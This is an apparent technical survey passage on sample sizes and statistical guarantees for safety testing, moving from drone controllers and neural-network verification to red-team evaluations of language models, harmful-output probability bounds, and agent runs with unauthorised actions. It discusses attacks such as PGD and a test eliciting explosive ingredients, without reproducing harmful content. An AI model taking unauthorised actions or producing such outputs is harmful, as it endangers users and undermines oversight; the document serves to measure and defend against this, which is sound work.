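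### Does conformal prediction need fewer samples?

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) aims to make a warning system, such as one that alerts a driver to a likely collision, miss at most a share ε of dangerous situations. According to its analysis, conformal prediction needs a number of dangerous examples proportional to 1/ε, while standard PAC learning needs a number proportional to 1/ε². If ε is 1%, that could mean hundreds of examples instead of tens of thousands.

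The 1/ε² comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) examples even if the system misses none. Luo and colleagues describe this as the tightest bound possible up to constants, but for small miss rates the exact binomial bound is much tighter. With no misses, it needs about ln(1/δ)/ε examples. For a 5% limit on misses:

- ordinary conformal prediction needs at least 19 dangerous examples,
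- the exact binomial bound needs 59 for 95% confidence,
- Hoeffding's inequality needs 600.

Lowering the limit to 0.5% multiplies the number of examples needed by about ten for the conformal and binomial methods and by a hundred for Hoeffding's. The number needed for the PAC guarantee therefore also grows in proportion to 1/ε, and at 95% confidence it is about three times the conformal number. This scaling also holds when the test allows a few misses. If the true miss rate is half the limit, a test that permits five misses needs about 10.5/ε examples, whether the limit is 1% or 0.1%.

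The 1/ε² rule holds when a tester wants to measure, to within ±ε, a rate that is not small. If a warning system misses about half of all dangers, halving the margin of error takes four times as many examples, even with the exact method. A tester might need such a measurement to compare poor warning systems, but not to show that misses are rare.

The remaining threefold saving comes from asking for a weaker guarantee. Luo and colleagues give the example of tuning a system to a 5% miss rate with 30 dangerous situations. They correctly say that a fixed system catching all 30 does not prove with high confidence that it misses fewer than 5%. Conformal prediction doesn't prove this either. It sets the alarm threshold so that the miss rate averages about 3.2% over all possible calibration sets, but in 21% of those sets the true miss rate is above 5%. They say that the conformal guarantee "always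 holds", unlike one with a confidence attached, but this is true only because the average already includes the sets with high miss rates.

The weaker guarantee might be sufficient for an individual driver, who will probably face few collisions and so may care mainly about a low average chance of a missed warning. A company with a large fleet has more reason to worry about failures that occur together. If it calibrates the system once and installs it in every car, an unlucky calibration affects the whole fleet, so the company should want the 59 examples.

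Conformal prediction has a clearer advantage when the data are not independent. In Luo and colleagues' driving example, successive moments from one journey resemble each other, but each moment on its own can still be exchangeable with calibration moments from other journeys. The average guarantee then holds for each moment, though several warnings may fail together.

Both approaches need dangerous examples. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning system uses only the ranking of its scores, has T dangerous examples and may miss at most a share ε of dangerous situations, it must raise false alarms in at least a share 1−(1+T)ε of safe ones. With nine examples and a 5% limit on misses, that is at least half of all safe situations. Only dangerous drives count toward T, so if one recorded drive in 100 is dangerous, collecting 59 examples takes about 5,900 drives.

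### Which method fits which question

For a fixed controller and a pass/fail rule, counting gives the tightest of these limits with the shortest argument. The other methods are useful when the tester wants a distance or a region. All the results below assume 1,000 flights, and all except the row on exchangeable flights assume that the flights are independent.

| Question | Method | What to fix beforehand | Result for the drone |
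|---|---|---|---|
| How often does this controller fail? | Counting, with the Clopper–Pearson bound | Number of flights | After no failures, p is at most 0.30% with 95% confidence |
| Is p at most 1%? | Counting, with a pass mark | Number of flights and failures allowed | Accept after four or fewer failures; the chance of a false acceptance is at most 2.9% |
| What clearance will the drone keep on at least 99% of flights? | Training-conditional conformal prediction or one-variable scenario optimization | Rank of the distance to promise | Fifth smallest distance, with 97% confidence |
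| What clearance can we promise for the next flight if the flights are only exchangeable? | Ordinary conformal prediction | α | Tenth smallest distance, with 99% coverage on average over calibration sets |
| How does the clearance we can promise change with the wind? | Scenario optimization with two variables | Form of the line and number of flights to drop | With none dropped, at most 0.47% of flights break the promise, with 95% confidence |
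| Which of 20 wind limits is safe? | Fixed-sequence testing, or choosing on one sample and counting on another | Order of the tests, or which flights belong to each sample | A wind limit whose guarantee allows for the choice |

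## Verifying a network over a region of perturbed inputs

A controller that clears the obstacles in 1,000 simulated flights may still react badly to a small change in a camera image. To check for this, a tester starts from one reference input, such as an image of a wall for which the controller correctly steers left. The perturbation region is the set of inputs within a chosen distance of the reference, for example all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. The tester wants to know whether the controller steers left everywhere, or almost everywhere, in this region. Each sample is an altered image instead of a flight, and the result applies only to this region.

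### What a proof covers and what it costs

A deterministic proof covers every input in the region, so it makes no difference whether sensor noise or an attacker picks the input.

Most verifiers work on networks built from ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If we knew which case applied to each unit, the network would be a linear function, and its minimum over the region would be easy to find. But a unit whose sum can be positive or negative within the region gives two cases to check, and 50 such units give up to 2^50 combinations, about a quadrillion. Liu and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth on the hardest problems.

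Verifiers therefore begin with a conservative approximation. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives the example of a tiny network with two inputs and four ReLU units, whose output ranges from −33 to 18.9 over the chosen region. Suppose the output must stay above −40.

The quickest method, interval arithmetic, calculates a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it, and gives a final range of −56 to 32. This range is too wide because the method combines values that never occur together. One unit reaches its maximum of 7 only where its neighbour is at 6, but the method also pairs the 7 with a 0. A better method, linear relaxation, encloses each unit's bent function between two straight lines and gives −42 to 24.3. That still doesn't prove the requirement, so the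 verifier has to divide the region, or treat a unit's positive and negative cases separately, and try again on each part.

Such proofs can be fast for single images and small classifiers. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) used linear relaxation to find a provably safe distance around each of 31,635 images of handwritten digits. This took about four hours, or half a second per image, on a network with 1.7 million weights. The paper reports that proofs covering the whole input space rather than one region are feasible only for networks with a few hundred weights.

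Existing verifiers cannot handle large vision systems. Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory for YOLO detectors with images of 640 by 640 pixels. They report that the verifiers designed for object detection can handle networks with two or three convolutional layers followed by two or three linear ones, which are far smaller than any YOLO model.

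### Why random perturbations miss what an attacker finds

A tester who can't prove the property can still run the network on random points from the region. This works for a network of any size, but even a small image has so many dimensions that random sampling may almost never find a failure close to the reference image.

A 32-by-32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. Let the region be the ball of all images within a Euclidean distance r of the reference. Suppose the controller steers the wrong way whenever the image moves by r/10 or more in one particular direction, that is, a fixed pattern of slight brightness changes.

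Nearly all points in such a ball lie close to its surface, so a random point is about r away from the reference image. But this distance combines small movements in 3,072 directions, each typically about r/55. The failures begin at 5.5 times that movement in one direction, and only about one random point in 70 million moves that far. If they began at half that distance, about one point in 360 would reach them.

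A tester who draws a million points has a 1.4% chance of finding a failure. But an attacker who can calculate how each pixel affects the output can find one by moving the image along the pattern by only a tenth of the permitted distance.

After a million points without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that p is at most three in a million. The claim is true, since p is about one in 70 million, and more samples would only tighten the bound on how much of the ball fails. If the camera's noise resembles random points from the ball, the controller is very reliable. It is still easy to attack, because an attacker only needs to know where it fails.

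The gap between the effects of an attack and of random noise grows with image size. A YOLO input has about 1.2 million numbers. If they all contributed equally to a score, an attacker who shifted each one by the full allowance would change the score 1,920 times as much as independent uniform noise typically does, because the random shifts partly cancel out and the attacker's don't. The same happens in real networks, although they are not this simple.

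### Object detectors under random noise

Liu and colleagues developed their method for cases where an object disappears from a YOLO network's detections. The network first proposes many boxes, each with a label and a confidence. A filter called non-maximum suppression then discards boxes that overlap a more confident box with the same label. An object has disappeared if no remaining box has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. They measure overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and require at least 0.5 or 0.7.

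For each image, the method works as follows:

1. Run the network on 30,000 random perturbations and record the largest change in each output number.
2. Run it on 5,000 more. Find the smallest single factor by which the recorded changes must be multiplied to cover all the new outputs. This gives a range for every output number.
3. Use an optimization program to check whether the filter keeps a good box for every combination of outputs within these ranges.
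4. If the program finds a bad combination, use 2,000 further runs to estimate how far it is from anything the network really outputs. Remove a ball of that radius from the ranges and repeat step 3.

Step 2 has only one variable, the factor, so the scenario theorem gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how many numbers the network outputs. Liu and colleagues use this formula for the number of samples:

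n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ)/ε + 2 + 2 ln(2/ε)/ε

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the simplified formula requires 2,444 samples. The exact condition for one variable, (1−ε)^n ≤ δ, requires 688. Both are valid, but the simplified formula requires about three and a half times as many runs.

With one round of step 4, the complete method uses 37,000 samples to guarantee, with 98% confidence, that at most 2% of perturbations make the object disappear. Liu and colleagues calculate that an older scenario method would need over 11 million samples for the same guarantee, and a method called DeepPAC over 100 million.

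Counting needs far fewer runs. A tester can run the complete detector, including the filter, on random perturbations and check whether the object is still detected. If it is detected in all of 194 runs, the tester can claim the same 2% limit with 98% confidence. With 37,000 successful runs and no failures, the limit falls to 0.011%. The output ranges have an advantage over counting, because they hold for all output numbers at once. As long as step 3 succeeds without repairs, the tester can use the same ranges to check other objects and overlap thresholds without dividing δ among them.

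The researchers tested eight YOLO models on 100 photographs containing more than 520 objects, changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 or 2/255. To check the certificates, they also ran each detector on a million random perturbations. The method certified between 85% and 97% of the objects whose detection held under all of these perturbations. Among the objects it certified, detection held under all of them for at least 98.6%, and the few exceptions are compatible with a guarantee that allows 2% of perturbations to fail. The experiment supports the method's validity, although a million runs without a failure are much stronger evidence of robustness than the certificate.

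The method returns "unsafe" both when it finds a likely failure and when it runs out of permitted repairs, so "unsafe" may only mean "not shown to be safe". Liu and colleagues compared their certified overlaps with those reached by projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard adversarial attack. The two differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the certified overlap is a poor guide to what happens under attack. They say they aim for robustness to realistic disturbances such as sensor noise, not to worst-case attacks.

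### Segmentation networks and every pixel at once

A segmentation network gives each pixel a label, such as road or pavement. Certifying each pixel separately and combining the results with a union bound would give a very weak guarantee. An image of 720 by 960 pixels has 691,200 pixels, so each would get 1/691,200 of the total tolerance.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, avoid this by putting a single region around the network's entire output. They run the network on 4,000 random perturbations of an image, compress the outputs into fewer dimensions, and take the convex hull of the results, the smallest convex shape that contains them. A new output may lie outside this hull, so they run 8,000 further perturbations, find the nearest point of the hull for each output, and record the difference. They call this step the clipping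 block. Finally, they use conformal prediction to find a box that covers nearly all of these differences, and enlarge the hull by that box.

The enlarged hull gives each pixel a range of scores for every label. A pixel is robust if the lowest possible score of its original label is above the highest possible score of every other label. It is non-robust if some other label always has the highest score, and unknown in all other cases.

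The box comes from the second-largest of 8,000 calibration scores. The chance that more than 0.1% of new perturbations fall outside the region is therefore

0.999^8000 + 8,000 × 0.001 × 0.999^7999 ≈ 0.3%

So with 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of perturbations leave all the robust pixels unchanged at the same time. The calculation took an average of 5.6 minutes for a lung X-ray network with 14.8 million weights and 18.3 minutes for a street-scene network with 12.5 million. An earlier version of the method trained a small network as a stand-in for the large one and verified the small network deterministically, but it ran out of time or memory on the same perturbations.

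Hashemi and colleagues call their perturbations adversarial, which could mislead a reader. In one experiment, an "adversary" darkens some of the bright pixels, but the guarantee applies when the amounts of darkening are drawn at random from a stated distribution. An attacker who chose the amounts could look for a combination in the 0.1% that the guarantee does not cover.

The tester can again answer the simplest version of the question by counting. The tester uses the first 4,000 runs to list pixels that seem stable, fixes the list, and counts how many of 8,000 new runs change any pixel on it. If only one does, the tester can make the same 0.1% claim with 99.7% confidence. Computing the region is worth the extra work if the tester also wants to know how far each winning label's score is ahead of the others.

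### From one reference input to many

A certificate for one image gives no information about the next image the camera will record. Blohm and colleagues extend the claim by drawing the reference inputs themselves at random. For each one, they record the network's confidence in its answer, κ, and the distance ρ to the nearest input with a different answer. A separate program, which they call an oracle, finds this distance. Their guarantee has the form

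Pr[ distance < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ ] < ε / p_min

where p_min is a lower limit on the share of inputs that reach confidence κ. The guarantee is conditional on confidence because every classifier has inputs near the border between two answers, and there a tiny change is bound to alter the answer.

The method needs a sample large enough to be, with high probability, an ε-net, meaning that it includes at least one point from every corner-shaped area of the (ρ, κ) plane that has probability ε or more. If an ε-net contains no input with high confidence and a nearby failure, such inputs have probability less than ε, and this holds for every choice of ρ and κ at once. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels, because the argument uses only the two recorded numbers.

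Sampling 31,635 inputs gives a limit of 5%, with 99% confidence, for every κ that at least 5% of inputs reach. Lowering both 5% figures to 1% takes 989,534 inputs. A tester who fixes one pair of ρ and κ beforehand can instead count failures among the inputs that reach κ. If 90 such inputs are checked and none has a failure within ρ, the limit is 5% with 99% confidence. Finding those 90 takes about 1,800 draws if one input in 20 reaches κ.

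The meaning of the certificate depends on the oracle. If the oracle is a proof, the network is safe up to the recorded distance and possibly beyond it. If the oracle is an attack, the recorded distance is the distance to the nearest failure found, and a closer one may exist, so the certificate limits only how often that particular attack succeeds. Blohm and colleagues used proofs for networks with up to 1.7 million weights and the PGD attack for one with 9.5 million.

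They checked 230 certificates for 40 networks against 10,000 test images each, and 211 were consistent with the guarantee. The 19 exceptions are more than we would expect with a δ of 1%. One likely cause is that they made their samples by adding noise to validation images instead of collecting new ones. Under their theorem, the limit becomes (ε+Λ)/(p_min−Λ) if the sampled and real distributions can differ by up to Λ in the probability of any event. With the larger sample, a Λ of 0.1 percentage points raises the limit from 1% to 12%.

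When a proof serves as the oracle, this approach suits a common situation in which the camera records a random scene and an attacker then alters the image slightly. Sampling covers the random choice of scene, and the proofs cover the attacker's changes. The approach doesn't protect against an attacker who can also choose the scene.

### Sampled ranges inside a proof

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds when the range of each unit is narrower. Marzari and colleagues' method, PT-LiRPA, estimates these ranges by running the network on random inputs from the region and recording the smallest and largest value at each unit. It then uses the sampled ranges in the usual calculation. In their tiny network, 10,000 samples raise the lower bound on the output from −42 to −34.4. If the sampled ranges are right, this establishes that the output stays above −40.

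The sampled ranges are usually slightly too narrow, because random inputs rarely hit the extremes. The weaker of the method's two guarantees allows for this by requiring only that the bound hold, with a stated confidence, for at least a share R of the region. For a single unit, Marzari and colleagues set the number of samples at ln(δ)/ln(R), which is 459 for 99% of the region with 99% confidence (R = 0.99, δ = 0.01). But this formula covers only one end of a range, and using the smallest and largest values together takes 662 samples. The weaker guarantee is an ordinary PAC claim, and counting failures at the output would support it with fewer samples.

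The stronger guarantee covers every input in the region. The method widens each range by a margin calculated from the gaps between the most extreme sampled values. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, justifies this margin if values become rarer in a regular way as they approach the true extreme. Samples can't confirm that they do, because the gaps can look normal even when a narrow group of inputs that no sample hit produces much lower values. Even in the tiny network, the method slightly underestimates the maximum when applied directly to the output, giving 18.83 instead of about 18.9. Marzari and colleagues use this example to explain why they combine sampling with linear relaxation, whose slack usually makes up for such errors.

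They also prove a bound that doesn't need the assumption, using only a limit L on how fast a unit's value can change. This bound requires too many samples to be useful for images. If 3,072 inputs each vary over a range of 1, it requires more than 10^3,000 samples even when the allowed error is as large as L.

The chance of error also grows with the size of the network. If each end of each unit's range is wrong with probability q, the chance of at least one error among m units is at most 2mq. To keep 2mq to 1% in a network with 1,024 units, q must be no more than about five in a million. In a test on a network with at least that many units, the sampled bounds were tighter than those of a leading deterministic method only when q was 0.5% or more. At that level 2mq is above 10, so the theorem gives no confidence that all the network's bounds hold.

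In a separate comparison on ten images per network, with total confidence set at 99%, PT-LiRPA certified distances up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as those of two other probabilistic methods. It also gave answers for competition problems on which the leading verifiers had been inconclusive. Such problems are probably its best use, and Marzari and colleagues present the method as a complement to proofs. Anyone who reports such an answer should state the extreme-value assumption next to the confidence.

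### Probabilities calculated from proved bounds

*BaB-prob* and the hull-generation method of Li and colleagues also allow some failures, but they calculate p from proofs about parts of the region instead of by counting failures in a sample. If 96% of the probability lies in parts proved safe and 1% in parts proved unsafe, p must be between 1% and 4%. An unlucky sample can make these bounds wrong only if the program estimates the probabilities of the parts by sampling, as *BaB-prob* does in practice.

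This makes a great difference for rare failures. In the 3,072-dimensional ball, if a verifier could prove that all failures lie beyond r/10 in the one bad direction, geometry alone would limit the failure rate to one in 70 million. Supporting a limit that low by counting would take over 200 million runs without a failure. As with other proofs, the tester needs the weights, and the network has to be small.

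### Randomized smoothing and the network it protects

Randomized smoothing uses random samples to protect against attackers, but it changes the network to do so. The smoothed network returns the answer that the original gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the network would answer "steer left" for at least 99% of all noisy copies of an image. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts with it but still largely overlaps the original distribution. To reduce the share for "left" from 99% to 50%, the attacker has to move the image by at least 2.33σ. For any smaller shift, in any direction, the majority answer stays "left".

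The tester has to estimate the share by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the answer "left", the Clopper–Pearson bound gives a share of at least 99.70% with 95% confidence, and the safe distance is about 2.75σ. This is a PAC claim about the share, and it implies a worst-case claim about the majority answer.

The original network doesn't get this protection, because its failures might form a narrow spike that reaches almost to the reference image. Few noisy copies would land in the spike, so the vote would hardly change, but an attacker could deliberately give the original network an input inside it. Flying with the smoothed network requires running the original many times for every decision, which may be too slow on a small onboard computer. A larger σ can also worsen the smoothed network's answers on ordinary images, because too much noise hides details that the network needs.

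### Choosing by threat, access and size

The tester should consider the threat first, because it determines whether a bound over random perturbations is relevant. The network's size and the tester's access to its weights then limit what the tester can do.

| Threat | Access | Size of network | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Runs only | Any | Counting; an output region if the tester needs margins or many properties |
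| Random noise, with failures too rare to count | Weights | Small | *BaB-prob* or hull generation |
| Attacker who alters one known input | Weights | Small to medium | Deterministic verification; PT-LiRPA if that gives no answer |
| Attacker who alters inputs that arrive by chance | Weights | Up to 1.7 million weights in Blohm and colleagues' tests | Global certification with proofs as the oracle |
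| Attacker, and the smoothed network can replace the original | Runs only | Large | Randomized smoothing |
| Attacker, and the original network must stay | Runs only | Large | Attacks, which can find failures but give no bound |

For random noise, the tester should draw perturbations from the noise the camera produces. Experiments often use uniform noise because it is convenient, but Liu and colleagues' guarantee, like the one from counting, holds for any distribution from which the tester can draw independent samples.

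A drone that relies on an unmodified YOLO detector belongs in the last row if someone might tamper with what its camera records. The tester can still report a bound for sensor noise and the smallest change that made an attack succeed. If every attack failed, the report should list the attacks and their running times, because a better attack may still succeed.

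## Language models and agents

A drone controller gives the same steering command whenever it receives the same sensor readings, but a language model can usually give different answers to the same prompt. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the program running it draws one at random. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer the next time, so the tester has to choose between two failure probabilities.

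One of them is the probability p(x) that a single response to prompt x is harmful. If the tester generates n responses to the same prompt, they are independent draws, so the number of harmful ones bounds p(x) just as the number of failed flights bounds p for the drone.

The other is the average of p(x) over prompts drawn from a distribution D. This is the p of the earlier sections. To bound it by counting, the tester should draw a new prompt for every response. An average of 1% can mean that every prompt produces harm 1% of the time, or that one prompt in 100 always does and the rest never do. Suppose the second case holds, and a tester draws 200 prompts and generates five responses to each. There is a 13% chance that none of the 200 is a harmful prompt (0.99^200). All 1,000 responses are then harmless, and the counting formula gives a 95% limit of 0.30%, which is below the true average of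 1%. If the tester drew a new prompt for each of the 1,000 responses, the sample would contain no harmful prompts in only about one in 23,000 tests.

Published figures can leave unclear which probability they estimate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses the AI company Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic generated five responses to each prompt, and the risk to users depends on the share of responses that are harmful. Even if one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the four prompts could have produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses out of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

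### What a clean red-team run supports

In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke harmful outputs, often with a fixed list of prompts. Kaur asks what a laboratory may claim if none of the prompts succeeds. The paper reviews eight evaluation suites, including AdvBench (520 prompts), HarmBench (400), StrongREJECT (313), XSTest (250) and SafetyBench (2,100 in the version considered). Its calculations use only the number of prompts and an assumed harm rate, without running any model, and they ignore differences in what the suites measure. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe and test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so good results on either are weak evidence about harmful text.

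If a model's true harm rate is 0.1%, it has a 73.1% chance of passing all 313 StrongREJECT prompts and a 59.4% chance of passing all 520 in AdvBench. Kaur calls this chance the false-certification probability. It is calculated for a given harm rate, so it is not the chance that a model that has passed is unsafe. Bringing it below 5% at this harm rate takes more than 2,995 prompts, and none of the eight suites has that many. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

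If a test of 520 prompts produces no harmful outputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%, or about one in 174. For 2,100 prompts with none, the limit is 0.14%. These are standard Clopper–Pearson bounds, and a laboratory can report them without collecting more data.

Comparing two models takes far more prompts than testing one. If a new version halves the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a test with AdvBench has a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement. For an 80% chance, a laboratory would need about 3,679 prompts for each version.

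Kaur also measures how far a result should shift belief between a given harm rate and half that rate. For 520 prompts:

| Higher rate | Chance of a clean run at the higher rate | What a clean run favours | What exactly one harmful output favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Lower rate, by a factor of 13.7 | Lower rate, by a factor of 6.8 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | Lower rate, by a factor of 1.3 | Higher rate, by a factor of 1.5 |
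| 0.01% | 94.9% | Lower rate, by a factor of 1.03 | Higher rate, by a factor of 1.9 |

From this, Kaur concludes that when harm is common enough, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is easy to misread. At a rate of 1%, we would expect about five harmful outputs from 520 prompts, so seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate. Both results support the same conclusion, so the clean run doesn't outweigh the failure. A reproducible failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, and no number of clean runs can disprove that.

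The paper argues that no benchmark of feasible size is large enough to test for very rare harms. If a laboratory can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result shifts belief by less than a factor of two when the harm rate is below about 0.0014%. The 100,000 limit is an assumption about budgets, and a laboratory that generates and grades prompts automatically might run many more. Its result would then depend heavily on the prompts being independent and the grader being accurate.

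### Whether written prompts are independent draws

All these figures assume that the prompts are close to independent draws from one distribution. Hand-written prompts usually aren't independent, because their writers reuse a limited number of templates and rephrase the same ideas. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next.

A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. After a run with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends modeling the clustering statistically instead of putting the reduced number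 into the exact formula.

Either way, the tester needs a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a run with no failures. If every response is harmless, the results don't vary within or between families, so they don't show how strongly failures cluster. The tester can borrow a value from an earlier model that did fail, or count families instead of prompts. If 520 prompts came from 52 randomly drawn families and none failed, then with 95% confidence at most 5.6% of families would produce a failure when tested in the same way. This limit doesn't require ρ, but it is ten times weaker than the limit from 520 independent prompts.

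Correcting for clustering doesn't turn hand-picked prompts into a random sample, so the bound still doesn't describe the requests the model will receive. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks had a similarity score of about 0.18, compared with about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and user queries. The low score is expected because the benchmarks are meant to resemble attacks, and the comparison doesn't measure how closely they resemble real attacks. A tester could assemble a large pool of recorded requests and draw from it at random, which would give a valid bound for that pool.

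Laboratories rarely publish the information needed to make these corrections. In nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials, and none with any information about clustering.

### Red-team campaigns and agent runs

A skilled red-teamer bases each message on the reply to the last instead of working through a fixed list, so 100 such messages make up one trial, not 100. A second trial means starting again, preferably with a different person who knows nothing of the first attempt.

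A few such campaigns can be more informative than thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, one failure would multiply the odds by only 1.5. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a failed attack informative. Kaur recommends measuring the success rate on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability.

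For an agent, which is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, a trial is the whole run, like the whole flight for the drone. Suppose a tester runs an agent ten times on each of 20 tasks, and it takes an unauthorised action in 16 of the 200 runs. The 95% interval for the rate of such runs is 4.6% to 12.7%, and it applies to new runs on the same 20 tasks in equal proportions. If all 16 incidents came from two tasks, then 2 of the 20 tasks led to incidents, and the interval for the share of such tasks in general is 1.2% to 31.7%. This second interval is valid only if the tester drew the tasks at random from a larger collection.

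### A lower bound from the tree of possible responses

Sometimes a tester wants to show that the harm probability on a prompt is at least some amount, for example to prove that a model misses a requirement. The lower Clopper–Pearson limit is the smallest probability at which k or more harmful responses would be reasonably likely. If k is zero, this limit is zero however many responses are sampled, because "zero or more" harmful responses are certain at any probability.

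Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, get a positive lower bound by adding up probabilities that the model itself supplies. All possible responses to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The method explores a small part of this tree:

1. Start with an empty response and compute the probabilities of the next tokens.
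2. Extend the most promising branch. The score for each branch combines its probability with a measure of how closely the network's internal activity resembles its activity during harmful responses. To get this measure, the researchers compared 64 harmful and 64 harmless examples.
3. Check the text after each extension. If it is already harmful, add the branch's probability to a running total and leave the branch there.
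4. Stop when the computing budget runs out. The total is a lower bound on p(x).

The harmful branches don't overlap, so their total probability can't exceed the true probability of harmful output, provided that a harmful text stays harmful whatever follows it. The bound needs no confidence level because it doesn't depend on a random sample. If the search misses harmful branches, the total is smaller but still a valid lower bound.

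In one experiment, the researchers asked a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for the ingredients of an explosive and allowed each method 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful response, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of one ran from zero to about 5%. The tree search showed that this probability was at least 4 in 10 million at temperature 1. Lower temperatures make sampling favour likely tokens more strongly, and at 0.2 the bound was only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. A bound like this therefore has to be reported with its settings.

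Nazeri and colleagues say the harmful responses they found show that the model can't be certified as safe. This is true if "safe" means a zero probability of a harmful response. Whether the model meets a limit of one in a million is still undecided, because the true probability could be anywhere between 4 in 10 million and 5%. The bound also depends on what counts as harmful. This experiment counted any text containing one of three chemical names, so it would have included a refusal that mentioned one.

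### BEAVER and the comparison with sampling

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability from both sides. It also explores the tree, but it always extends the most probable unfinished response and checks each completed response against the chosen rule. At any moment, the total probability is divided among responses that passed, responses that violated the rule, and responses not yet settled.

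In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a model suggests a command for listing files, and any response containing certain dangerous commands violates the rule. After eight forward passes, each of which runs the network once to get the next token's probabilities, responses that follow the rule account for 58% of the probability, and one that violates it accounts for 9%. The other 33% is unsettled, so the probability of a violation is between 9% and 42%. These limits are guaranteed and can only tighten as the search continues. They also prove that no other method of this type can settle every response above a given probability in fewer forward passes.

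The BEAVER paper compares BEAVER with a sampling verifier on five models, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks: leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Each method labeled a prompt "risky" if it proved that the probability of a violation was above 10%, "safe" if it proved that the probability was at most 10%, and "open" if it proved neither. On toxic text, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the sampling verifier and used less than a quarter of the forward passes. On insecure code, it found 1.2 times as many risky prompts. On email addresses, where responses are very short, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many forward passes.

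The sampling verifier in this comparison draws complete responses and adds up their exact probabilities instead of counting failures. Drawing the same response twice therefore gives it nothing new, which makes it a poor stand-in for ordinary sampling. With the model Gemma-3-12B, at least 68% of responses to an average prompt in the toxicity test were toxic. For a prompt like that, ten responses are usually enough, because four toxic ones are sufficient to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is above 10%. Ten responses take at most 320 forward passes, while BEAVER used 595 on average. However, BEAVER's verdict is certain, whereas a tester who counts failures on 300 prompts has to divide δ among them to be confident in all the verdicts at once.

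Counting has a larger advantage when the tester wants to show that harm is rare. With Qwen3-4B on toxic text, BEAVER left an average of 22% of the probability unsettled, and searching seven times as long only reduced this to 18%. BEAVER can't prove a violation rate below 1% until almost all of the probability is settled, whereas 299 sampled responses with no violations support that claim with 95% confidence. The responses in these tests were at most 32 tokens long, and the number of branches grows quickly with length.

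Wadhwa and colleagues also compared BEAVER with their own implementation of the method by Nazeri and colleagues, using 50 prompts per task. Nazeri's method certified fewer prompts as risky, such as 20 against BEAVER's 47 for Gemma on toxic text. It could not certify any as safe, because it gives only a lower bound on harm. The comparison favors BEAVER, because the other method looks for rare harmful responses and this test concerns rates above 10%. Both methods need the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can use them only on models with public weights.

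BEAVER can be combined with counting to make a claim about many prompts. In the toxicity test, a program generated 5,000 prompts by pairing 50 requests with randomly varied instructions to misbehave, and the researchers drew 300 of them at random. Unlike hand-written prompts, these are independent draws from a known distribution. For Qwen3-4B, BEAVER found 54 risky and 142 safe, and left 104 undecided. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 54 out of 300 is 13.8% to 22.8%, but only its lower end bounds the true share of risky prompts, because some undecided prompts may be risky too. Counting every prompt not proved safe as risky raises the upper limit to about 58%. These figures don't measure how often real users send such prompts.

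### Correcting for the grader

A person or program has to decide which outputs are harmful, and at this scale it is usually another language model. Suppose the grader misses 30% of harmful outputs. The rate it reports is then only 70% of the true rate, so after 520 prompts with no reported harm, the limit has to be corrected:

0.57% / (1 − 0.30) = 0.82%

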